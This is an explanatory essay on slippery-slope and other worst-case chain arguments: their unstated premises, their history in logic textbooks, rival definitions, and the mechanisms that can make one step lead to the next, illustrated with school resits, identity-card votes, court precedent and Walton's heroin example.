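# Worst-case chain arguments: how "A leads to B leads to C, so avoid A" works and where it fails

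## What a worst-case chain argument is and the two premises it leaves unstated

A worst-case chain argument is an argument against a first step, usually one that looks harmless, on the ground that it will lead through other steps to disaster. People use such arguments against new laws, new medical procedures and small exceptions to school rules. The best-known kind is the slippery-slope argument, in which each step is small and makes the next one easier to take or harder to refuse. It is also called the thin end of the wedge or the camel's nose, after the camel that puts its nose into a tent and is soon completely inside. Logic textbooks usually list the slippery slope as a fallacy, but many of the philosophers, lawyers and psychologists who have studied it think some instances are good arguments.

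For example, a teacher wants to let students resit one test, and a colleague objects: "If we let them resit this test, they'll want to resit every assignment, and then grades won't mean anything." The resit is the first step (A), the demand to resit every assignment is the middle step (B), and grades losing all meaning is the last outcome (C). The colleague has found nothing wrong with A itself and objects to it only because of C.

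### The two missing premises

The colleague has made two predictions and left the listener to draw the conclusion. To get there, the listener has to supply two further claims, the link premise and the badness premise. In full, the argument runs:

1. If the school allows the resit (A), students will demand to resit every assignment (B).
2. If they demand that, grades will come to mean nothing (C).
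3. Link premise: A must lead, or will probably lead, to C.
4. Badness premise: C is far worse than A and B, and worse than giving up A.
5. Therefore the school should not allow the resit.

The link premise adds an assumption to the first two lines. Students can demand whatever they like, but grades suffer only if the school gives in, and a school that can refuse one resit today can presumably refuse fifty next year. The colleague must therefore believe that granting A will weaken the school's power or will to refuse later, but has given no reason for this.

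Worst-case chain arguments normally leave premises unstated. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton (2015) calls such arguments "compressed" because the speaker names the first step and the disaster but skips what lies between. One of his examples is the warning that if Britain accepts voluntary identity cards, it will end up with compulsory ones. Walton notes that, on its face, this is only a prediction. A critic who wants to assess it as an argument has to fill in the missing parts, and risks attacking a premise the speaker never held. It is fairer to supply the most modest linking premise that would still support the conclusion, usually that one step will probably, rather than necessarily, lead to the next.

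The badness premise, by contrast, goes unstated because speaker and audience normally share it and so don't notice it. In 1792 Thomas Taylor published *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, a spoof of Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. The joke was that if women had rights, animals would be next. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette points out in *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005) that this could persuade only readers who were quite certain that animal rights were ludicrous. Most of Taylor's readers were certain of that. Few people now find the idea ludicrous, even if they think it mistaken, so the chain has lost its force although its links haven't changed.

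### "Must", "might" and "probably"

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. With "must" in the link premise, the resit argument is valid if we also assume that the school should choose the better of its two options and that refusing the resit prevents C. Allowing the resit does whatever good a resit does but makes C certain, while refusing it gives up that good and avoids C. By the badness premise, C is worse than losing that good, so the school should refuse.

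A valid argument is sound only if its premises are also true, and most worst-case chain arguments that fail in their "must" form are valid but unsound. The entry *Fallacies* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that states its value premise: without college you will get no degree, without a degree no good job, and without a good job no enjoyment of life; you should be able to enjoy life; so go to college. The steps connect properly, but the entry faults the second and third claims, about jobs and enjoyment, as doubtful. Logicians therefore class the slippery slope as an informal fallacy, an argument that seems better than it is for reasons its form does not reveal. A formal fallacy can be recognized as invalid from its form alone.

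Replacing "must" with "might" makes the argument invalid. The American law professor Eugene Volokh gives an example in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). A town that creates a police department may later arm it, some officers may become willing to shoot innocent people, and a police state may eventually follow. Volokh observes that all of this has happened somewhere. A police state is also worse than having no police. These premises are true, but the conclusion that towns should do without police is false, and almost nobody accepts it.

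Weighing the risk of C against the benefit of A can repair the argument. The conditional probability of C given A, written P(C|A), is how likely C is if A happens. If we still assume that refusing A prevents C, refusing is the better choice when P(C|A) multiplied by the badness of C is greater than the good A would do. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, the psychologists Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2006) measure the strength of these arguments by the same two quantities. On their account, a fallacy is just an argument that gives its conclusion little probability. Two slippery-slope arguments with the same wording can therefore differ greatly in strength because their subjects differ.

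Most people who defend such arguments in print claim only that A will probably lead to C, and some claim less. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman (2003) explain that by one argument leading to another they mean that the first makes the second more likely, though perhaps not highly likely and certainly not inevitable. Volokh also says that A can help bring about the later step without logically requiring it. Replying that A doesn't have to lead to C therefore doesn't refute these defenders.

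Both sides went wrong at this point in a British debate in February 2015. Parliament had agreed to let doctors create babies with genetic material from three people, to spare children from faults in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Opponents called the procedure the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* answered that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. That is true, but the opponents only needed to claim that approval made later approvals more likely. They had not supported that claim, since they left out every step between mitochondria and designer babies. Walton calls the exchange a stalemate until the opponents fill in the steps, which seems right.

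LaFollette notices that arguers who retreat to "probably" often put the word in the premise and drop it from the conclusion. They argue that A will probably lead to something wrong, then conclude that A is wrong, often with as much distaste as if it were wrong in itself. Yet if the only thing against A is what may come of it, people who give it up ought at least to regret the loss. The colleague at the school would have to say something like "we had probably better not, which is a pity for the students who had a bad morning", and few people argue in that tone. In a review of an earlier book by Walton, Wibren van der Burg reports its conclusion that this form of argument becomes a fallacy only when its user pushes too hard or words it too strongly.

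### From Sidgwick's wedge to Beardsley's textbook

The earliest book on informal logic that Walton knows of that identifies this form is Alfred Sidgwick's *The Application of Logic* (1910, reissued by IWP Books in 2021), which describes the objection to "a thin end of a wedge". Sidgwick wrote that people who raise the objection fear that once we begin on a course "there is no knowing where we shall be able to stop" while remaining consistent. One of his examples is close to the resit. A schoolmaster refuses one boy a harmless exception because he would then have to make exceptions for other boys on less harmless occasions.

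Sidgwick thought the form so common that any newspaper would supply examples. He quoted a newspaper editorial against paying for school meals out of local taxes. The writer complained that the state had already relieved parents of the duty to educate their children. If it relieved them of the duty to feed their children too, the case for clothing the children would be stronger than ever, and housing them would be an easy next step. Sidgwick also cited a court case in which the authorities in charge of a bridge wanted a cyclist to pay the toll for carriages, because a bicycle, like a carriage, has wheels and carries its rider. The other side replied that, by that reasoning, a man on roller skates would have to pay it too.

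Sidgwick put these two cases under one heading, but they work differently. The leader writer was forecasting what governments and parents would do. The cyclist's side argued that the authorities' reason proved too much; they made no forecast and did not fear a rush of skaters. Much of the later dispute over definitions is about whether to keep the two kinds of argument together.

Sidgwick criticized the wedge objection as vague, but he did not treat it as a fallacy either. The objector sees a wide principle behind the proposal, the proposer sees a narrow one, and the principle is indefinite enough to allow both readings. Only a close comparison of the cases can settle who is right.

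Later textbooks treated the argument less charitably. Monroe Beardsley's *Thinking Straight* listed the slippery slope as an informal fallacy in 1966, though Beardsley acknowledged in the fourth edition, of 1975, that some instances are good arguments. Walton searched Google's database of books for the phrase "slippery slope fallacy" and found no use of it in 1960, a slight rise by 1980, and then a tenfold increase that peaked in the 1990s.

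By that time Trudy Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, had found that textbooks disagreed about what the supposed mistake was. Some located it in vague words, some in the demand to treat similar cases alike, and others in predictions of a chain of bad events. She distinguished four types of argument that shared the name and argued that two of them need not involve any logical error. Many textbooks now keep the fallacy label but add a concession like Beardsley's. The University of Arizona's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a chapter for students, calls a chain fallacious only when it jumps from a minor premise to a major conclusion without enough evidence.

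### Four arguments that resemble it

Suppose the colleague had said only that marking a second set of papers would take up the teacher's weekend. That is a plain argument from bad consequences, which says that A has a bad consequence, so avoid A. Every worst-case chain argument is an argument from bad consequences, but most arguments from bad consequences are not worst-case chains. LaFollette gives the example of raising the speed limit on American interstate highways to 90 miles an hour. Opponents can point to what happened to road deaths when the limit rose from 55 to 65 and expect more of the same, without relying on a slippery slope. A delay between the act and the harm does not create a slippery slope either. A man who sets explosives above a Swiss village on a month-long timer has, barring some freak intervention, caused an avalanche rather than just taken the first step towards one.

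Walton complains that students who have just learned the phrase "slippery slope" apply it to any argument from bad consequences. This mistake can put speakers on the defensive when they have only mentioned a side effect.

The colleague might instead have said: "You are offering a resit because some students had a bad day. Students have bad days with every assignment, so your reason covers all of them." This is a consistency argument. In LaFollette's analysis, someone making such an argument takes a reason for doing one thing, shows that it would also justify a second, unacceptable thing, and concludes that it fails to justify the first. The bicycle and the roller skates fit this pattern. Since the argument contains no prediction, the teacher cannot answer it by promising that nobody will ask for more. The teacher has to find a relevant difference, such as a fire alarm that interrupted only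 this test. The argument defeats only one reason for the resit, and a better reason could still justify it.

A third version is "If one student gets a resit, all two hundred must have one, and we shall have no time left to teach." The harm comes from many acts together, each as innocent as the first. LaFollette's example is a lawn that ten thousand walkers will damage, though one will not. No act is worse than the one before it, and none leads to a step of a new and more serious kind. Sidgwick's schoolmaster comes close to this argument, but his worry about "other occasions when it would not be so harmless" makes his a slippery slope argument.

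The last relative is the heap paradox, or sorites, a puzzle about words traditionally attributed to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, since one grain is too little to make the difference. Repeating this step often enough leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The paradox involves no disaster and no advice against removing the first grain, but it shares with a slippery slope the lack of a clear boundary. Between one fair second chance and a free-for-all, there may be no particular number of resits at which a school obviously ought to stop. Inferring that the two don't differ would be a further mistake, which some textbooks call the argument of the beard. Allowing one resit is a very different policy from allowing fifty, even if no exact number divides them.

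### Rival definitions of the slippery slope

People still disagree about which of these arguments the term "slippery slope" should cover, and the resit example is classified differently under each of the main proposals.

Volokh's definition is the broadest. He counts as a slippery slope any situation in which a decision you might like ends up "materially increasing the probability" that others will later make a decision you oppose. The route can be logical or psychological, gradual or sudden, and the two decisions need not lie on a common scale. Whether to support the first decision depends on how much you like it, how much you dislike the second, and how likely the first is to lead others to the second. In his blog post *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, Volokh stresses that the argument he has in mind is psychological. The fear is that people in the legal system will fail to keep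 the two decisions apart in practice, even though the decisions may be perfectly distinguishable.

The word "increasing" in Volokh's definition means that the argument depends on how much more likely the bad outcome is with A than without it, or P(C|A) minus P(C|not A). Volokh adds in a footnote that refusing A can itself have bad results, including the feared decision, if voters turn against what they see as obstinacy. That possibility removes one of the assumptions that made the "must" version of the resit argument valid. If students who cannot resit even one test would campaign until the school dropped grades altogether, refusing the resit would not prevent that outcome.

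LaFollette objects that Volokh's definition covers every argument from bad consequences. This goes too far, because Volokh requires a later decision by other people, which rules out an argument that a faster motorway will cause deaths. But LaFollette is right that the definition includes cases with no real slope, where one decision leads directly to another. His own account has four parts: an action seems permissible at first sight; through "a series of small analogous steps" it will probably lead to certain circumstances; those circumstances are immoral; so the action is (probably) immoral. By this standard the colleague's objection is incomplete, because it goes from one test to every assignment without the stages between, perhaps a second test, then a piece of coursework, each a little like the one before.

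Corner and colleagues call an argument a slippery slope only if it predicts that people will come to accept something they now reject. They contrast two arguments against legalising cannabis. One is that more people would get smoking-related breathing problems, which is an ordinary bad consequence. The other is a slippery slope, because it predicts that attitudes to harder drugs would soften until a drug such as cocaine became legal too. Their later paper, *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), traces this change in attitudes to shifts in the boundaries of categories. In the school example, the step from A to B can be a slippery slope, because teachers might well come to regard resitting everything as normal. The step from B to C is an ordinary consequence, because grades could become meaningless without anyone coming to approve of that.

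Martin Hinton's *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) takes the opposite approach to LaFollette, who sets the logical versions aside to study the causal ones. Hinton holds that a causal chain, however long, is an ordinary argument from consequences with more storytelling. He sees a distinct form only where the first step deprives us of an argument against later ones. In his scheme, accepting a proposal would break a principle that people have accepted until now and need in order to argue against further proposals. The last of those proposals is clearly undesirable, so they should reject the first. The later proposals may never arrive; the argument requires only that nobody could consistently oppose them if they did.

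This lets Hinton show exactly where a bad argument fails. Some American campaigners argued that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage with children, relatives or animals. Same-sex marriage did break the traditional principle that marriage joins a man and a woman, and most people would agree that the later cases are unacceptable. But the bans on those cases never depended on that principle, since a man may not marry his sister even though she is a woman. The resit argument fails for the same reason. Allowing a resit would break the principle that a student's first attempt is the one that counts, but a school has other reasons for refusing to reopen every assignment, such as the teachers' time and the weeks that students already had to do the work.

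Hinton concedes that critics could accuse him of hijacking the term, and his definition does exclude much of what people ordinarily mean by it. It also separates things that tend to occur together. LaFollette observes that a logically flawed slope may still influence people, who tend to treat similar cases alike even when they could tell them apart. A teacher may know that an interrupted test differs from a late essay and still find it hard to refuse the second student. Walton tries to unite all the types by a single feature, a loss of control at some point, but Hinton rejects that as well. Researchers who study how people use these arguments tend to use looser definitions. Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, require only a claim that "a small, innocuous change will lead to cascading negative consequences".

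Hinton's analysis is useful even to those who keep the wider meaning. He notes that a slippery-slope argument contains two arguments, one that the first step leads to the last, and another that the first step should be rejected because the last is bad. The second argument varies little between versions. The first argument can rest on a forecast or on a principle, and these call for different replies. If the colleague is forecasting, the teacher should look at what happened in schools that allowed a resit. If the colleague means that the school would have no principled way to refuse the next request, the teacher needs a rule that allows this resit and excludes the others, with a reason for each limit.

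## What can make one step bring on the next

The link premise holds only if the first step changes something for the people who will decide on the next one. Otherwise, those who reject the last outcome today will still reject it tomorrow. A single resit, for example, would have to change the teachers' workload or opinions, the students' expectations, or the school's rules. Walton uses the word "driver" for whatever makes this change and so pushes events from one step to the next. His examples include precedent, public acceptance, vague language and the pleasure of taking a drug.

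A common reply to these arguments is that we can do the right thing now and refuse to do the wrong thing later. In *Paternalist Slopes* (2007), Whitman and Rizzo answer that "we" is ambiguous, because other people may be in charge by then, and they may be unable or unwilling to see the difference. Even the same people may decide differently once the first step has changed their circumstances. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, they imagine a country that starts paying for everyone's health care out of taxes. Taxpayers who never minded what their neighbours ate now help pay for the resulting medical care, which gives them a new reason to support restrictions on fat and sugar. They can still refuse such restrictions, but doing so now costs them money.

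Volokh gives the fullest list of drivers. Most of his examples have only a first step and a final outcome, so each covers a single link. A longer chain would need a driver at every link. Most of the examples are also hypothetical. Volokh wants to show that a slide could happen under plausible conditions, and he calls for research on when it does happen, though he admits this research is hard.

### Lower costs and laws that need enforcing

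Volokh's main example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. Police who don't know where the guns are would have to search every home, rely on informers or accept that many owners will keep theirs. A register gives them the addresses. It might also help them search legally. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids searching every house in a town, but a magistrate might treat an entry in the register as sufficient reason to search one particular house. Registration can therefore lead to confiscation without changing anyone's mind about whether it is right, by making it practical enough for people who already liked the idea.

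Gun confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though Volokh says no one can be sure that registration helped to cause it. He lists six ways registration could lead to confiscation, including changed attitudes and political momentum, and finds only the two about cost fairly plausible. Even someone sympathetic to the argument can therefore suggest a cause much more easily than show that it operates.

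He works through a second case with numbers. A town is considering video cameras on its street lamps. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanently stored recordings, and 60% want the full system. But 30% of the people in the second and third groups think any system costs too much. A proposal for the full system would get 42% of the vote and fail, while a proposal for plain cameras would get 56% and pass. A few years later, the cameras are already up, cost is no longer an objection, and the full system gets 60%. The people who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the system they opposed. They could have prevented it by voting against the cameras, or perhaps by insisting on a model that cannot work with face-recognition software.

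Volokh suggests asking what information, equipment, experience and legal powers any new measure would give the government, and what else those would make cheaper or easier. Experience is easy to overlook, but voters often oppose a large scheme because they expect officials to bungle it, and a small scheme that runs well removes that objection.

A first step can also create a problem that a harsher step would solve. In an invented example of Volokh's, marijuana is legal, and voters can keep it legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with intrusive searches and strict penalties. Any change in the law needs 55% of the vote. Some voters, 20% of the total, think a ban slightly unwise but an unenforced law much worse, because it leads people to ignore laws in general. They would rather have no ban, but once there is one they want it enforced. The strict ban would get only 50% if proposed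 at the start. The lenient ban gets 60%, and then the strict ban also gets 60%, because these voters now support it.

### A vote on identity cards

The same mechanism works with only three groups of voters. Suppose a country without identity cards is considering voluntary ones (A), and opponents warn that these will lead to compulsory ones (C). The figures are invented.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
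|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No cards | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| 35% | Voluntary | No cards | Compulsory |
| 25% | Compulsory | Voluntary | No cards |

Voluntary cards beat no cards by 60 to 40, because the second and third groups both prefer them. Someone then proposes making the cards compulsory, and that wins by 65 to 35, because the first group now sides with the third. No voter has changed their mind, but the country now has compulsory cards, which would have lost to no cards by 75 to 25 if those had been the original options.

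The slide depends on the first group, which likes the middle position least. Its members might reason that a card people can decline costs nearly as much to run as a compulsory one and is useless against anyone with something to hide. Many political preferences are instead what Volokh, using the standard term, calls single-peaked, meaning that a voter's liking for the options falls steadily on either side of a favourite. People who want no cards, for example, would often prefer voluntary cards to compulsory ones. When everyone's preferences are single-peaked and stay fixed, moderates with the deciding votes have little to fear, because they can join the radicals to pass the moderate measure and then join the traditionalists to block anything further.

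The slide happens only if a fairly large number of voters are all-or-nothing. If voters making up 15 of the first group's 40 percentage points preferred voluntary to compulsory cards, the second vote would be a tie, and with any more the voluntary scheme would survive. In a case like this, the link premise is a claim about how many people hold a particular set of preferences, so a decent opinion poll could test it and neither side has to argue about it in the abstract.

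The warning is also a better argument for some listeners than for others. If the 35% vote for voluntary cards, they end up with compulsory ones, their last choice. If they vote with the first group instead, they get no cards, their second choice. So they have a good reason to reject a measure they like, and the 25% have an equally good reason to propose it. Volokh thinks voters with little time can sensibly be suspicious of a modest proposal when its backers are known to want a larger one, although he grants that this habit may make political debate nastier.

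But the slide lasts only if the last step is hard to reverse. The 75% who prefer no cards to compulsory ones could vote to abolish them the next day, returning the country to where it started. Rizzo and Whitman describe a similar cycle, in which a country adopts generous welfare and then tighter immigration rules, although 98% of its people would rather have kept things as they were. They say such a cycle need not continue indefinitely, because reversing a policy often costs too much. A government with compulsory identity cards may have signed long contracts and moved its tax and health records to the new register. The spending could also change the first group's ranking. If they disliked cards mainly because of the expense, they may prefer compulsory cards to none once the money is spent, and a vote to abolish the cards would fail by 65 to 35.

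### Changed attitudes

The drivers so far can work without changing anyone's view of what is right, but others depend on changing it. Volokh observes that people often treat legality as evidence that something is acceptable. This can be a mistake or a reasonable shortcut. For example, someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, may reasonably infer from the ban on it that Congress consulted experts and found it dangerous.

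His best example is *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the American Supreme Court allowed the police to record the numbers a person dialled without first getting a warrant. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress considered letting the government track the addresses people emailed and the web pages they visited. Most people on both sides argued about whether this resembled recording telephone numbers, rather than whether the court had been right to allow that. They had also forgotten one of the court's reasons, which did not apply to the internet. Callers knew that the telephone company kept such records because they saw their long-distance calls listed on their monthly bills.

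Volokh conjectures that a first step shifts attitudes most where people have no firm opinion, trust the institution that took the step and find the subject complicated. If he is right, a warning about shifting attitudes is more believable for data protection than for abortion, on which many people made up their minds long ago.

A first step can also change which options look extreme. In one experiment that Volokh describes, people chose between a cheap and a mid-range camera, and half thought the mid-range one was the better deal. When the experimenters added an expensive third camera, people chose the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Other researchers found a similar effect with mock juries. A total ban on handguns may look drastic when the moderate proposal is a ban on small, cheap handguns. After that proposal becomes law, the total ban may look moderate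 beside a ban on all firearms. Other experiments suggest a related effect, in which one case can shift the boundary of a category.

Laws can influence opinion even when the police hardly enforce them. For example, Volokh says that bans on smoking in public places strengthened the feeling that people shouldn't smoke there. He also quotes two newspaper reports about Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 an official of the health commission, which was then concerned with children's access to cigarette machines, said there was no slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in places that included restaurants and taverns. The order of events fits the slippery slope warning, but opinion about smoking could have changed over those seven years regardless of the rules on machines.

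### Tolerance of small changes, and shifts in power

Sometimes a step succeeds because few people pay attention to it. Volokh imagines a proposal to ban .50-caliber rifles, which are rare. Most voters would not much care. They have limited time for politics and would rather spend it on large proposals, so on small ones they follow the politicians, newspapers or campaign groups they usually trust. Anyone who fights hard against a small proposal looks like a crank. Reporters and editors also lose interest by the sixth or seventh change in a series. Several small changes may therefore meet less resistance than one change of the same total size.

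Some campaigners deliberately proceed in small steps. Barbara Fass, a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported banning assault rifles, told a television interviewer that gun control had to go "one step at a time". But Volokh concedes that people may object more to a long series of irritations than to one sharp change.

A first step may also change who has power. In another of Volokh's invented cases, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban would lose with 47.5% of the vote. The legislature then requires expensive safety classes for new buyers, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40%. If both groups keep the same opinions, 53% of voters now favour the ban. A victory can matter even when it changes only how powerful a movement seems. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control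 measure, in 1991, supporters of further controls said that the gun lobby no longer seemed invincible. Legislators can rarely measure a lobby's strength directly, so they judge it partly by whether it has just won or lost.

### Extension of precedent

In courts, the most obvious way one step leads to the next is through precedent, the practice of deciding new cases in line with old ones. But "this would set a precedent" is a weak argument by itself, because a judge can usually give a reason narrow enough to cover only the case at hand. For example, if the US Supreme Court allowed a ban on racial, sexual and religious insults, it could say that only bigoted insults have so little value that the law may punish them, leaving all other rude speech protected.

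Later judges, however, may not find the narrow reason convincing. Volokh imagines a court of nine on which four justices would let the government ban all insults. The other five would rather protect every insult than see every insult banned, but some of them would prefer to punish only bigoted insults, while the rest think that singling those out is worse than either extreme. A ruling that allowed a ban on all insults would at first lose by five votes to four. A ruling that allowed a ban only on bigoted insults would pass, and its critics among the five would then join the original four to extend it to all insults. The same mechanism is at work in the identity-card vote.

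Volokh suspects that a similar process expanded free speech in the United States in the twentieth century. Courts first gave strong protection to political speech, then extended it to entertainment in 1948 and later to most speech about sex, partly because judges could not find a workable line between politics and entertainment.

Kindness can drive a similar process. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who want to spare a sympathetic person from a harsh rule but also want a reputation for following precedent. Only an unusually soft-hearted judge will make the first exception, but later judges can point to earlier cases, so each new exception takes less compassion than the last. The rule ends up weaker than most of the judges would like. Rizzo and Whitman also give the example of a student who asks for a make-up exam without the required doctor's note because a great-aunt has died. If the professor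 agrees, it is unclear whether the professor has overlooked the rule once or changed it, and the next bereaved student will naturally say that it has changed.

They illustrate the general pattern with a numerical example in which cases sit on a scale from 1, the clearest case for some action, to 0, the clearest case against it, and judges treat two cases as alike if they are less than 0.1 apart. A court approves the action in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.90 because it resembles the last, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.10. As with the heap of sand, no single step looks wrong. Much therefore depends on which case comes first. If the first case had come from the other end of the scale, the court would have moved the opposite way and refused the action in nearly every case.

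Courts sometimes refuse the first step for this reason. In 1989, when the Supreme Court considered whether a state could punish a protester for burning the American flag, Justice William Brennan asked whether the government could then forbid people to burn state flags or copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He argued that judges could choose which symbols to protect only by their own political preferences. Walton identifies four things in this argument that can make one step lead to the next: binding precedent, the pressure to be consistent, vague legal terms and the rule that similar cases deserve similar treatment.

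### Walton's scheme and the first dose of heroin

Walton thinks that all slippery-slope arguments share one basic form, and he illustrates it with an invented family. A fellow student offers Alice a free sample of heroin at a party. Her father, Bob, has always told her never to take drugs, but now he reads about addiction and tries to give her a proper argument. The scheme starts from the fact that Alice is considering a first dose. Its other premises are these:

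1. Sequence: the first dose would lead to a second, and so on through further doses to the last outcome.
2. Gray zone: somewhere in the sequence is a stretch in which Alice may become addicted, but nobody can say exactly where it begins or ends, because people differ.
3. Control: until some point in that stretch, Alice can stop.
4. Loss of control: after that point she cannot stop, and she will go on to the end.
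5. Catastrophe: at the end she loses her health, her family, her career or her life.

Bob concludes that Alice should not take the first dose. He says that pleasure leads from the early doses to later ones, and that once her body depends on the drug, withdrawal symptoms make it very hard to give up.

Bob's argument about addiction needs the premise that one dose leads to another. If heroin gave no pleasure and nobody ever wanted a second dose, he could still warn her that the first might kill her, but that would be a simple argument from bad consequences.

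Without a gray zone, the argument would support a different conclusion. If everyone became addicted at exactly the tenth dose, Bob's reasons would count against the tenth dose but not the first nine. This is why Walton considers a bright line, a boundary that people can see and keep to, one of the most important replies to a slippery-slope argument. He adds that a critic may use this reply before anyone knows where the line will go, since courts often find one by testing a rule on new cases. That seems too generous to the critic, because a line can't stop anyone until someone has drawn it.

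If Alice had no control because she was already addicted, advice not to start would come too late. If she never lost control, Bob would have to show that she would freely choose to continue. Walton's scheme fits politics less well than it fits addiction, because nobody in the identity-card vote is ever unable to stop. The 35% who want voluntary cards lose control only in the sense that others outvote them. A political warning based on the heroin example therefore needs some reason other than addiction why one step would lead to the next, such as a count of votes.

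The premise that the chain ends in catastrophe can also be false. Regular coffee drinkers get headaches when they quit and may well have lost some control over how much they drink, but few would say their first cup was a mistake.

Walton considers an objection that Alice might make: "Thanks for the warning, but I'll stop before I reach the gray zone." He replies that the standard argument doesn't claim that she might lose control with the very first dose. Bob may add that claim, though he risks sounding as if he is trying to scare her. But without some claim of this kind, the premises support stopping early rather than never starting. Bob can make a more modest case for never starting. Since nobody knows where the gray zone begins, Alice can't tell which early doses are safe, and each one gives her a reason to take another. The first dose offers her only an evening's pleasure, so even a small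 risk of addiction makes refusing it the better choice.

Walton also wavers about how certain the slide has to be. In his general description, he says that after the loss of control the sequence "inevitably proceeds" to catastrophe, but in a footnote to the heroin example he says, more accurately, that it is not inevitable, since medical help may work.

A case that Walton quotes from Burgess (1993) avoids most of these difficulties. A doctor has to choose between two drugs. One works better, but the patient will become tolerant of it and eventually need a lethal dose. The other is merely adequate. If the patient cannot realistically switch drugs during treatment, the doctor should prescribe the adequate one. We know that tolerance drives up the dose, the patient cannot go back, and the patient gives up little by taking the adequate drug. Few political examples come close to meeting all three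 conditions.

### Stopping part of the way

Most slopes have places where people could stop. In *Which Slopes Are Slippery?* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about what makes a stopping place hold. He separated two complaints about a slope, either of which may be true without the other. One is that the slope ends in something horrible. The other is that any stopping place would be arbitrary.

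Williams also separated reasonable distinctions from effective ones. As Whitman and Rizzo explain it, a distinction is reasonable if someone can give a sensible argument for it, and effective if people can defend it "as a matter of social or psychological fact". A voting age of eighteen is effective but not very reasonable at the boundary, since nobody becomes wiser on the day they turn eighteen. A distinction can also be reasonable without being effective, as when the teacher knows that an interrupted test differs from a late essay but still finds it hard to refuse the second student.

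Both sides make mistakes by overlooking this distinction. Critics who point to a sensible difference between the first step and the last also need to show that people will respect it. Many arbitrary lines last for generations, yet supporters often assume that no line will last once they have shown that every possible line is arbitrary.

Rizzo and Whitman are less confident about arbitrary lines. Their example is a rule that allows the execution of murderers with an IQ of 71 or more and of nobody below that. The rule settles individual cases, but people can then ask why the limit should not be 70, or then 69, so the slippery slope now applies to the rule itself. They think a line is more likely to hold if people see a reason for it. In the abortion debate, some people propose drawing the line when the fetus has a working cerebral cortex, the part of the brain responsible for thought. That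 would permit some early abortions but not the killing of infants. But a vague reason can make matters worse. American courts decide whether a work is obscene partly by asking whether it has serious artistic or other value, and judges can disagree about that almost without limit.

Another method is to take the decision away from the people who might slide. Volokh points out that a constitutional right to own guns could make modest gun controls easier to pass, because owners who trust the courts to block confiscation have less reason to fight registration. Without such a barrier, a country may reject a good first step because too many people fear where it might lead.

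Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* describes a person whose values change along the way. In its example, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Then he hears of a weaker pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Taking it for a million dollars, which he could give to charity, seems a good bargain. He might decide that five pills would be safe, since a man with 95% of Gandhi's reluctance would still be very peaceful.

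The Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill has only 95% of his original reluctance, and is a little less worried about violence. If each version of Gandhi is content to become five percentage points less peaceful than he is now, but no more, the original would stop at 95%, but the man at 95% is willing to go to 90%, and the man at 90% to 85%. This continues until he is killing people in the street, which would horrify the original Gandhi even though every version followed his own values.

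Refusing even the first pill would prevent this, but Gandhi would give up a million dollars to avoid almost no harm. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a stopping place while he still has his original values, and to give himself a strong reason not to go further. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most precious possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on the same option without discussion because it stands out. Here, the number five stands out only once Gandhi commits himself to it.

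The fence works only if it is stronger than the temptation to move it. Gandhi can enlist a friend, but a legislature usually cannot bind the next one, and its members may not agree on where they wanted to stop. The example also assumes that each pill reliably changes Gandhi's values. The person making the argument has to show that a new law or a single resit has such an effect.

### Where a slide is more likely, and in which direction

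Rizzo and Whitman name four conditions that make a slide more likely, other things being equal. They write about courts, but the conditions apply more widely. The first is disagreement about the reasons behind a rule. If one judge thinks case A resembles B for one reason, and another thinks B resembles C for a different reason, the court may move from A to C although no single principle connects them. The second is vague language in the principle, as when courts may cancel a contract because of "coercion" but people disagree about what that includes. The third is a principle that is clearly stated but hard to apply. Judges who must choose the most economically efficient outcome rarely have the facts to work it out, so they copy earlier decisions that look similar. The fourth is a loose intellectual tradition, in which people can easily introduce new principles that conflict with the old.

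In *Paternalist Slopes*, Whitman and Rizzo apply these ideas to policies that steer people towards better choices without forcing them. An employer might enrol all its staff in a pension plan and leave them free to opt out. Whitman and Rizzo note that opting out can be free, slightly troublesome, expensive or impossible, with no obvious break between one and the next. They also point to something that can prompt the next step. A study of American pension plans found that automatic enrolment brought more people in, but many stayed with the low savings rate and cautious investments the plan chose for them. The two effects on total savings roughly cancelled out. Anyone who introduced the policy to raise savings now has a reason to set a higher rate.

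This account of how pressure could build up is reasonable, but it doesn't show that pensions will become compulsory. Whitman and Rizzo themselves say that vagueness makes a slide more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Laws are full of vague words like "reasonable", and most of them have not led to disaster. A gradual scale between a mild policy and a harsh one makes a slide possible, but something still has to cause each step along it.

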